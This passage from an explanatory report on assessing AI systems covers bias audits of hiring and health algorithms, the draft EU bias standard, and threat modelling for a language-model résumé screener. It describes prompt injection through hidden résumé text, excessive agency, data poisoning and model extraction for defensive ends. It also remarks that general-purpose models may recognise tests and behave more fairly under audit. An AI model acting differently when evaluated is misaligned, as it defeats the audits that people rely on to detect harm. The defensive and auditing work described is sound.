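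In that experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled their share, while the group's share of all costs fell modestly, from 16.5% to 12.1%.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. An assessment that relied on doctors to correct the bias would have overestimated their effect.

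To find this kind of bias, an assessor needs information about what matters, in this case illness, as well as about what the software predicts (its target). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question on whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a statistical method for comparing possible targets. Its developers reported that, on the same health-care problem, data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of what was available, was enough to identify the least biased of three targets. AEquity can only compare targets that someone has thought of and recorded.

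A model's inputs can worsen the bias caused by a biased target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates this problem using the same case. The checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening was a significant predictor. Screening has nothing to do with strokes, but it identifies people who see doctors often. Such an input could make a model look more accurate while it misses people who rarely get care.

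### Testing language models

An assessor can test a language model that reads résumés by submitting the same résumé under different names and checking whether the result changes. This would be impossible with real applicants, but economists have long tested employers this way using invented applications. One US study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed, sent about 83,000 of them to 108 large companies.

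The résumé experiment that Wilson and colleagues reanalyzed used 80 names that signaled Black men, Black women, white men or white women. The original researchers added the names to anonymized versions of real résumés and tested three models in nine occupations. Using many names matters because a result based on one or two could reflect something other than race or gender, such as how common the names are or what social class they suggest.

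Each of the original results summarizes either the size of the gap or its frequency, but not both. When GritLM ranked accountants and auditors, résumés with white names had an advantage of about 10%. That is the size of a typical gap, but it doesn't show how often gaps occur. The models also significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, but a preference for white names could mean 30 white candidates in the top 50 or all 50.

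An average impact ratio can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much a tool's results vary. Wilson and colleagues give the example of two tools whose impact ratios both average 0.85. The tool with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below 0.8 in any one use. They calculated the margins of error for GritLM by bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 random samples from its results.

The models in this experiment turn text into numbers and compare them, so the same résumé and job description should always produce the same score. A chatbot usually has some randomness built in, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot recommends an interview for a certain résumé 70% of the time, whatever name is on it. If an assessor asks once under each of two names, the two answers will differ 42% of the time, even though the name has no effect. With 100 answers per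 name, chance alone can produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between the two names' interview rates. With 1,000 answers per name, the gap can be about 4 points.

Collecting 1,000 answers about one résumé gives a precise result for that résumé but little information about any other. Collecting ten answers about each of 100 résumés takes the same effort and is more informative. The assessor also has to group the answers by résumé in the analysis, because a z-test that treats all 1,000 as separate applicants would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

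Bias is harder to measure in free text. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarize each candidate, there may be no selection to count, although one summary might emphasize leadership and another gaps in employment. The assessor has to turn the text into numbers, such as how often it mentions leadership or expresses doubt, or a rating of how strongly it recommends the candidate. Raters should not see the candidate's name, and at least two of them should score some of the same texts to check that they agree. A second language model can rate far more text than people can, but it may share the first one's biases. Its settings also matter, as the experiment in *Beyond accuracy* showed.

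Changing the name on a résumé shows only whether the model responds to the name. Real résumés also differ in other ways that correlate with sex or race, such as career breaks, colleges and hobbies, and a model that gives no weight to names may still score applicants lower for those. The pymetrics software scores people on how they play games and is not given their names, so a test with paired names would find nothing. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found adverse impact in its recommendations for real applicants. An employer that uses a language model would need to test it with invented applications before launch and check real outcomes afterwards.

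### The draft European bias standard

The European standard for these choices, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It will set out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems, and it supports Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which governs data. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, refers to prEN 18283 as a binding part of its own requirements, so a delay to prEN 18283 could affect both.

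In February 2026, the committee was still revising the text after a three-day workshop in Delft. It aimed to send the text to the European Commission by June 15 and then open it to public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed the standard as under development. The German standards body, DIN, now sells a draft edition dated November 2026, according to its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

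A draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final formal vote and be published sooner, under an exceptional measure that the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted for AI. The committee would then address any comments in the next version, so the first may still have weaknesses that reviewers spotted. A draft can also fail the enquiry vote, which would delay it. The standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its first enquiry vote, ETUC reported, although it was published later in 2026.

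After a standard is published, the Commission still has to check it against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers who follow the standard are legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Meanwhile, developers can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 international specification on treating unwanted bias in software that sorts cases into categories or predicts numbers.

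The published scope of prEN 18283 covers bias in data and bias from design choices, but gives no pass mark like the four-fifths rule. It describes bias as what the developer or deployer does not want, judged by their own specification of the system. Read narrowly, this description could exclude the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health-care algorithm. The developer specified that the algorithm should predict costs, and it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients.

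## What bias audits have missed

New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audits, so outsiders can see how auditors work. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), analyzed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

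### What the New York audits reported

Just over half the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had a smaller collection, in which 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

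The audits did pick up signs of possible discrimination. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

The clean results are harder to interpret. Auditors are supposed to compare each group with the most-selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, which means the auditor used a different comparison group. This can make a disparity look smaller. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. The lowest group's ratio is 0.75 relative to the highest group but 0.90 relative to the middle one. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which explained that its way of combining data sometimes had this effect.

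Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, many audits gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

### Scores that never came from the tool

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

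For some of the test data, the auditor used a standard programming function to generate random scores for imaginary applicants, then calculated impact ratios from those scores. Every group gets about the same mix of high and low scores this way, so a tool that rejected every woman would still have a ratio close to 1. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. One online dashboard that relied entirely on test data showed all its results in green, its color for "clear".

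Invented applications can reveal bias, but only if someone runs them through the tool. Random scores contain no information about it.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits it was missing for most. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants who did not state their group could change the reported ratios. Suppose an auditor knows that 100 applicants belong to a certain group and that the tool selected 50 of them. The highest selection rate for any group is also 50%, so this group's reported ratio is 1.0. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If they all belonged to this one, its true selection rate could be as low as 50 / 150, or 33%, if the tool rejected them all, and as high as 100 / 150, or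 67%, if it selected them all. The corresponding ratios would be 0.67 and 1.33.

In general, if a group has $n$ known applicants of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, then:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the highest group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio. A result at the top of the range, 1.33, would not be reassuring either, because this group would then have the highest selection rate, and any group still at 50% would have a ratio of 0.75 compared with it.

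Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios had ranges extending below 0.8. This doesn't mean that 70% of the true ratios were below 0.8, because the method assumes, for each group in turn, that every unknown applicant belonged to it, which can't be true of all the groups at once.

Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. If the group in the example makes up half of the known applicants, only 25 of the 50 unknown ones belong to it, and its ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

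The choice of assumption matters most for small groups. Suppose an audit has 1,000 known applicants, including 20 from a small group, and the tool selected ten of those 20. The group of another 100 applicants is unknown, and the highest selection rate is again 50%. Under the first assumption, all 100 could belong to the small group, so its ratio could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.83. Under the second, only two of them do, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.09.

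Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased. Even the 28% is based on a worst-case assumption about which unknown applicants the tool rejected. But after reviewing research on how employers collect this information, the researchers thought unknown applicants were unlikely to resemble the known ones so closely.

The researchers had only the published summaries, so they could show where bias might be hidden, but not whether any particular audit had missed it.

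### How pooling hides a disparity

The New York law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooled data would explain this, but the reports don't make clear whether that was the cause. A pooled audit can cover many employers. As of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms, according to Fortune (2026).

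Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaging the two makes the problem disappear. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 464 of 800 (58%) | 0.97 |
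| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | 0.63 |
| Both | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

An auditor who sees only the bottom row will report a ratio well above 0.8. The finance ratio is far below 0.8, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the warehouse passes 60% of applicants from each group and the finance department passes 30% from each. If 80% of one group apply to finance and 80% of the other apply to the warehouse, the pooled selection rates are 36% and 54%, a ratio of 0.67, even though the groups have equal rates within each department.

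Pooling can be justified because many employers have too few applicants to test separately. If an auditor publishes the pooled figure along with the counts for each job and employer, readers can see both the overall pattern and any job that departs from it.

### Three studies of one vendor

The best-documented case of a disparity that earlier checks did not reveal involves pymetrics, a vendor that tests job applicants with online games. Three studies of its models each addressed a different question.

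The company's own researchers looked at about 400,000 candidates screened by 60 models it had built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.93, which would not prompt an investigation under US guidance. But the ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8.

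The second study was an outside audit that pymetrics paid for. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), examined the company's code in the summer of 2020, along with the records of seven models it had built for clients. They mainly wanted to find out whether pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it, as the company said.

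The auditors found that pymetrics' code calculated the ratios correctly and that its models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also posed as a dishonest client by feeding in manipulated employee data, but could not get a biased model past the checks. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

Pymetrics ran its pre-release test on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who later apply for a particular job may be quite different. The auditors acknowledged this but noted that pymetrics said it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover those later tests or combinations of race and sex.

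Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics's records of real applicants' outcomes. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings. The records cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers first pooled all the applications, as the company had done, and then separately tested each position that had enough data.

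| Group | Share recommended | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the threshold. But 82 positions showed adverse impact against them, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions as often as it recommended the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

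The affected positions made up a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of the applications. They averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with an average of at most 166 for the other positions tested. This difference in size is probably partly statistical, since the test is more likely to miss a gap in a small position.

Stanford HAI's summary of the study says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to such positions, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

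Even pooling by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with pooled ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Yet Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2021 auditors had agreed not to examine combined groups such as Black women because US regulators did not treat them as protected categories.

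The three studies are consistent. A model can pass on a balanced reference group and then favor one group among the people who apply for a job, and the average ratio across many such models can still be 0.90. The outside audit's result was correct for the narrow question it covered, but it didn't give an employer enough evidence to conclude that the software was fair to its applicants.

### How far the pymetrics findings go

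Race is missing for about 60% of the people in the data, so the problem with the New York audits applies here too. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. This expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the true ratio for a given position could be higher or lower than the measured one if applicants who stated their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

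Some of the data was missing because some employers did not let pymetrics ask about race. The company told its 2021 auditors that more than 75% of players answered its survey. It also gave them an internal study of four clients' applicants, which found that demographic groups were similarly willing to answer. This makes it less likely that nonresponse distorted the results, although four clients are a small part of the company's business.

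The data end in 2022, so they don't show how the software performs now. They record recommendations, not hires. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a likely rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, but they don't know how each employer used the scores. They also couldn't measure how well applicants would have done the job. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make a practice illegal.

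The news program Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for comment on the study. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told the program that the company actively tries to remove bias but that its algorithm still has some. In a white paper published before the study, pymetrics (2023) said that it removes bias from every algorithm before release and makes "frequent checks" on real applicants.

The study doesn't show why those checks failed to prevent the disparities. The company may have checked pooled results or used a less sensitive test. It may also have found some of the problems and replaced the models, but the four years of data would still include their earlier recommendations. Company records of which models were replaced, and when, would help explain this.

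### Choosing what the auditor sees

An employer or vendor that pays for an audit usually wants a good result and often controls the data. In *Auditing Employment Algorithms for Discrimination*, Brookings examined early audits of hiring algorithms and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

One way to get a good audit result is to select the data or model with the most favorable numbers and report those. Gerchick and colleagues call this discrimination-hacking, a term they take from work by Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant.

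Suppose a screener's true pass rates are 60% for one group and 45% for another, a ratio of 0.75. In a test with 200 applicants from each group, it has about a 25% probability of scoring 0.8 or higher by chance. If the vendor runs the same test on four separate quarters of data, the probability of at least one passing score is 69%. With ten attempts, it is 95%. The vendor can then give the auditor the unaltered data from a passing test, and the auditor will calculate the ratio correctly.

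The same thing can happen with models. A developer might train ten equally biased versions, test each one on a different small sample, and submit the version that happened to pass. Choosing the fairest of several models is good practice when the difference between them is real. To check that it is real, someone has to test the chosen model again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

The screener is less likely to pass a larger test by luck. With 2,000 people from each group, its chance of passing a single test falls to about 2%. The reference group that pymetrics used was about that size, so a difference between that group and the applicants is a more likely explanation for pymetrics' results than luck.

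New York's rules leave other choices open, including which months of data to use and whose data to pool. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors told researchers that bad actors could exploit this freedom. For tools that produce a score, auditors have to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 10%.

Employers also influence which results remain public. Some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. One auditor passed its clients' tools even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This could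 mean that its clients' tools were fair, that its standards were low or that clients kept the failures private.

### When the audited system is not the one in use

An audit can use the right data and still not show how a system behaves in real use. A vendor could give the auditor a different version from the one its clients use. It could also build software that recognizes a test, such as hundreds of résumés identical except for the name, and treats those résumés more evenly than real ones. General-purpose AI models may do something similar without anyone intending it, since they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

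Perhaps more often, the vendor updates the product after the audit. The New York audits frequently lacked a version number, so a reader comparing the 2023 and 2024 audits couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed in good faith that the code and data they received matched what pymetrics used. As a partial check, they watched an employee train and release a model. They also kept their planned tests secret from the company. They found that the release system did not repeat the bias tests automatically, so a data scientist could technically have released an unchecked model. The main safeguards were a checklist of more than 100 questions and review by a colleague.

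A stronger check is to compare the audited system with the live one. The auditor could take a random sample of real applications from the employer's records, run them through the audited version and see whether the scores match those in the records. If the software always gives the same score to the same input, any mismatch needs an explanation. For a chatbot whose answers vary, the auditor would have to compare averages over many runs.

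### What to ask when reading an audit

A published audit might state only that a tool's lowest impact ratio is 0.92 and that it "passed". An employer thinking of buying the tool can make fuller answers a condition of the contract, while an applicant has to rely on what the employer publishes. Either should look for the following:

- **Whose applications are these?** The audit should name the employers, jobs and dates, and say how much of the data came from the employer that is publishing it. If the data are not from real applicants, it should explain how someone produced them and whether they went through the tool.
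- **What are the counts for each job?** With the number of applicants and the number selected, a reader can recalculate the ratios and see which ones rest on a handful of people. The audit should also say which groups it left out.
- **How many applicants are of unknown race or sex, and how many of them did the tool select?** In the example with 50 unknown applicants, learning that the tool had selected 25 of them would raise the lowest possible ratio from 0.67 to 0.8, if the comparison group's rate stayed at 50%.
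- **Does the cutoff match the one the employer uses?** If not, the audit should add the ratios at the employer's own cutoff.
- **Is the audited version still in use?** A version number and the date of the last change would answer this, along with a comparison against live results.
- **What else did the auditor or vendor try?** The audit should list the other models, periods and cutoffs that someone tested, with their results, and link to earlier audits.
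- **What happened after a low ratio?** If the employer changed the tool or stopped using it for some jobs, the next audit should show whether the disparity shrank among real applicants.

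## Working out how a system could be attacked

While a bias audit measures how a system treats people in ordinary use, a threat model sets out what an attacker could want from the system, how they could get it and what stands in their way. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, places threat modelling in the design and development of a system.

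### Building a threat model

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read the 5,000 job applications it receives each year and to send emails. The assessor starts by drawing a diagram of where information goes. A converter extracts the text from each applicant's file and passes it to the model. The model can also read the recruitment mailbox and a database of 20,000 old applications. It writes a score to the database, where recruiters see it, and passes messages to a mail program, which sends them to applicants. A supplier runs the model on its own computers. The assessor marks every point where text from strangers enters, because an outsider can attack the system there without breaking in.

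The next step is to list what is worth protecting. Here that includes applicants' personal details, the integrity of the ranking, and the employer's email address, which applicants trust.

The assessor then names the attackers, who have different goals and levels of access. An applicant wants an interview and can submit a file. A fraudster wants personal data, or a trusted address to send scams from, and can submit hundreds of files. A recruiter with a grudge already has a password to the system.

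After that, the assessor lists the routes each attacker could take, ranks them, and assigns each one a defence and a person responsible for it. ETSI requires organizations to deal with any new security risks whenever they add or change a setting, so an organization that let the model send attachments would have to revisit the analysis.

### The main kinds of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in the data a model learns from. If the employer tunes its model on past hiring decisions, someone with access to those records could alter them so that the model favors certain applicants. Developers tend to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. ETSI therefore tells them to record where they got public training data and when.

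Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that its developer did not intend it to follow. An applicant could hide a sentence in a résumé telling the model to award the top score. A recruiter wouldn't see the sentence, but the model would read it. ReversingLabs quotes Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, who explains that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel. Each defence therefore makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

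Other attackers study a model's answers to extract information. They may be able to infer private details from its training data, or whether a particular person's record was in it, and they can also copy the model. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers sent an internal model enough queries to build a working copy. They found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, then used them to make the original approve computing resources it should have refused. Applicants would find this attack much harder if they never saw their scores, which is a good reason for the employer not to reveal them.

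An attacker can also reach a system through its suppliers. According to SC Media, a language model's supply chain includes other companies' models, training data and add-ons as well as ordinary software, and attackers could tamper with any of them. ETSI's standard requires an organization to repeat the evaluations of any released model it intends to use, and to justify in writing its use of any poorly documented component.

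The last kind of attack exploits what the model is allowed to do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for a system with more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. An applicant's hidden instruction could make the employer's model email other people's applications to a stranger. The assessor should record that attack as one sequence of events, because the prompt injection, broad permissions and leak of private data might each look minor as separate entries.

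### How access changes the ranking

The employer could give the tool's model wide or narrow access. With wide access, the model can read everything shown on the drawing and email anyone. With narrow access, it sees one application at a time and can only return a score. Ordinary software then chooses one of three fixed letters and sends it to the address on the application form. The supplier deletes each file after a month, so it holds about 400 at a time.

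The assessor might estimate how many people each threat would harm in an average year:

| Threat | Wide access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the model email out old applications | 10% chance × 20,000 people = 2,000 | About 0 |
| Criminals break into the supplier and take applicants' files | 2% × 20,000 = 400 | 2% × 400 = 8 |
| Hidden instructions make the model send fraudulent job offers | 5% × 5,000 = 250 | About 0 |
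| Someone tampers with the data used to tune the model | 1% × 5,000 = 50 | 50 |
| Hidden instructions raise an applicant's own score, costing someone else an interview | 50 attempts × 20% success = 10 | 10 |

Narrowing the model's access doesn't make it harder to fool, but an attacker gains much less by fooling it. The largest threat almost disappears, and tampering with the tuning data moves from fourth place to first. The employer should therefore secure the hiring records used for tuning next.

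These estimates could be badly wrong. If the chance of the email leak is 1% instead of 10%, the expected number of people harmed when the model has wide access falls to 200, and the break-in at the supplier ranks first. Narrow access prevents the leak whatever its true chance, because a model that never receives the old applications can't send them. Security tests can replace some of the guesses with measured attack success rates. The assessor also has to describe each harm, because a lost interview and a leaked medical detail count the same in a head count.

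Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP similarly advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's own defences, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. ETSI likewise requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance if the agent generates new behavior on every run. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly. His argument is somewhat persuasive for agents that do open-ended work, but a tool that sorts job applications needs only a score and three letters, and ordinary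 software can enforce that limit whatever the model generates.

### Assessing the system around the model

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company said they gained access over several months by staging fake job interviews, tampering with a developer tool and compromising AI tools that Binance used internally, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that the attack also involved an employee's compromised computer.

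An assessor who tested only the model inside an AI tool, by giving it hostile text and reading its answers, would have missed most of this sequence, because the interviews, the computer and the developer tool were all outside the model. The hackers presumably valued the AI tool for what it could reach. Binance's response included repairs outside the model. It rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

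The employer's drawing should therefore include the computers of the engineers who maintain the tool, the software they install, and the credentials the tool uses to open the mailbox and database, as well as the path of a résumé. Someone who steals those credentials could read 20,000 applications without submitting a résumé.

The narrow design could still be flawed if the software shows the model one application at a time but holds a password to the whole database. Although a hidden instruction would then achieve little, anyone who stole the password would get the whole database. The employer therefore has to restrict what the password gives access to, as well as restricting the model.

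The theft shows why a model's good test results are weak evidence about the system that contains it. One case isn't enough to establish that a better threat model would have prevented the theft.

### What the frameworks contribute

Microsoft's STRIDE method helps an assessor cover every part of the drawing. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (impersonating someone), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). The assessor checks two of these for each group of people outside the system, three for each data store or flow, and all six for each program. The employer's drawing has two groups of people, two stores, eight flows and three programs, so the assessor makes 2×2 + 2×3 + 8×3 + 3×6 = 52 checks.

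STRIDE is older than today's language models, and an analyst using its six categories could overlook the possibility that a résumé contains instructions. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, covers such attacks. CyberDefenders, a training company, counts 16 attacker goals, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Fourteen of the goals come from MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

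*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalog monthly and has added a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Because of the monthly updates, an assessor should record which release they used. The catalog can also help in choosing defences. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one of those could stop several attacks.

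OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, updated in August 2026, ranks risks by priority. Prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information is second, and excessive agency is third, up from sixth. For the first time, OWASP used records of real incidents in the ranking. It collected 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incident data made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and practitioners' votes made up the rest.

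Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk. The list is more useful for suggesting risks to consider than for ranking them, because the danger of an injection depends on what the particular system can do. OWASP (2026) also has a separate list for agents, which suits a tool that sends email, and has taken on a standard for enforcing limits while an agent is running.

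The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives assessors common definitions of terms such as "poisoning". It classifies attacks by characteristics such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. NIST issued a new edition in 2025, but EN 304 223 still refers to the 2023 edition.

EN 304 223 is the only one of the five written mainly as requirements. It assigns them to developers, organizations that run AI systems and organizations that control the data. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

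The standard requires organizations to analyze threats ("shall") but only recommends that threat models cover attacks specific to AI ("should"). Its examples of these attacks are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data. Hidden instructions appear in the introduction but not among the examples, so an employer that used the examples as a checklist could miss three of the five threats in the table.

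### One assessment or two?

The common impact-assessment forms, including Canada's questionnaire, include few questions about how a system could be attacked, and some leave that to a separate security assessment. An assessor could probably complete any of them without asking whether text in a résumé could make a hiring tool send email.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains the separation: security work protects a system from its surroundings, and safety work does the reverse. A threat model could therefore list every possible attack on a résumé screener and still not mention that the screener rejects carers. Khlaaf also warns that methods for scoring threats are subjective, but sees a place for threat models inside a wider risk assessment because a threat can be treated as one type of hazard.

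The case for combining the two is that a leak of disability records harms applicants whether an attacker or a careless employee caused it. Defences can also cause harm. An employer that rejects every file with hidden text may reject résumés that contain image descriptions for blind readers. A security team working alone might never check which applicants its filter excludes.

Secrecy is the main difficulty in combining an impact assessment with a threat model. Outsiders benefit from reading an impact assessment, but a full threat model would show attackers where to start. The two also need different experts and schedules, since an annual review is far too slow for a catalog of attacks that changes every month. A single overall rating could also let good security offset serious unfairness, or the reverse.

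Two linked documents would avoid most of these problems. Both teams would use the same drawing and list of harms. The public assessment would state that someone could obtain applicants' files, while the confidential threat model would explain how. One official should read both before approving the system. An impact assessment should begin when an organization is deciding whether to create a system. ETSI's standard fits this arrangement because it requires organizations to consider security risks at that same point.

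### How much threat modelling misses

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) counted the threats that people missed when analyzing ordinary software. Ten teams of master's students used the technique, called STRIDE, on a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalog applied to the system, then checked each team's report against that list.

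Teams reported an average of 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 81%, but average recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, was only 36%. When the researchers repeated the exercise with four more teams and a version of the system that had login and access controls, precision was 76% and recall was 31%.

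One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realize how much they had missed. An employer therefore can't judge a threat model by how long it took or how confident its writers are.

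Experienced professionals might do better than students. But the study counted only threats in STRIDE's catalog, which the students could consult, so overlooking an attack outside the catalog did not count as a miss. For a new kind of AI system, a team might find an even smaller share of all possible attacks.

Using several teams should help, because in the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If each team has an independent 36% chance of finding any given threat, two teams together would find 59% of the threats and three would find 74%. Real teams share training and checklists, so the gain would probably be smaller.

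A longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a case study from the car industry in which one team used STRIDE and listed 27 threats, while another used a variant that concentrates on the most important risks and listed 13. Neither list contained an incorrect threat, but 15 of the STRIDE team's entries had too little detail to assess, leaving it with 12 usable threats to the other team's 13. Only one team used each method, so the result may be due more to the people than to the methods.

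Later research has often not measured missed threats. For example, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) counted only correct and incorrect threats, so it can't show how complete the threat lists were.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment to test whether diagrams and language models help people judge if a proposed threat is real. Such help could reduce false alarms, but participants are given the threats, so this experiment also won't measure whether a language model helps people find more of them.

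Researchers could use the case studies in MITRE ATLAS to test directly whether a language model helps teams work out how a system could be attacked. Teams would write threat models of the systems in those cases, with and without a language model, and researchers would count how many included the route the attackers took. As with lists of harms, the cases would have to be new to both the teams and the model.

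## Testing security and reading the results

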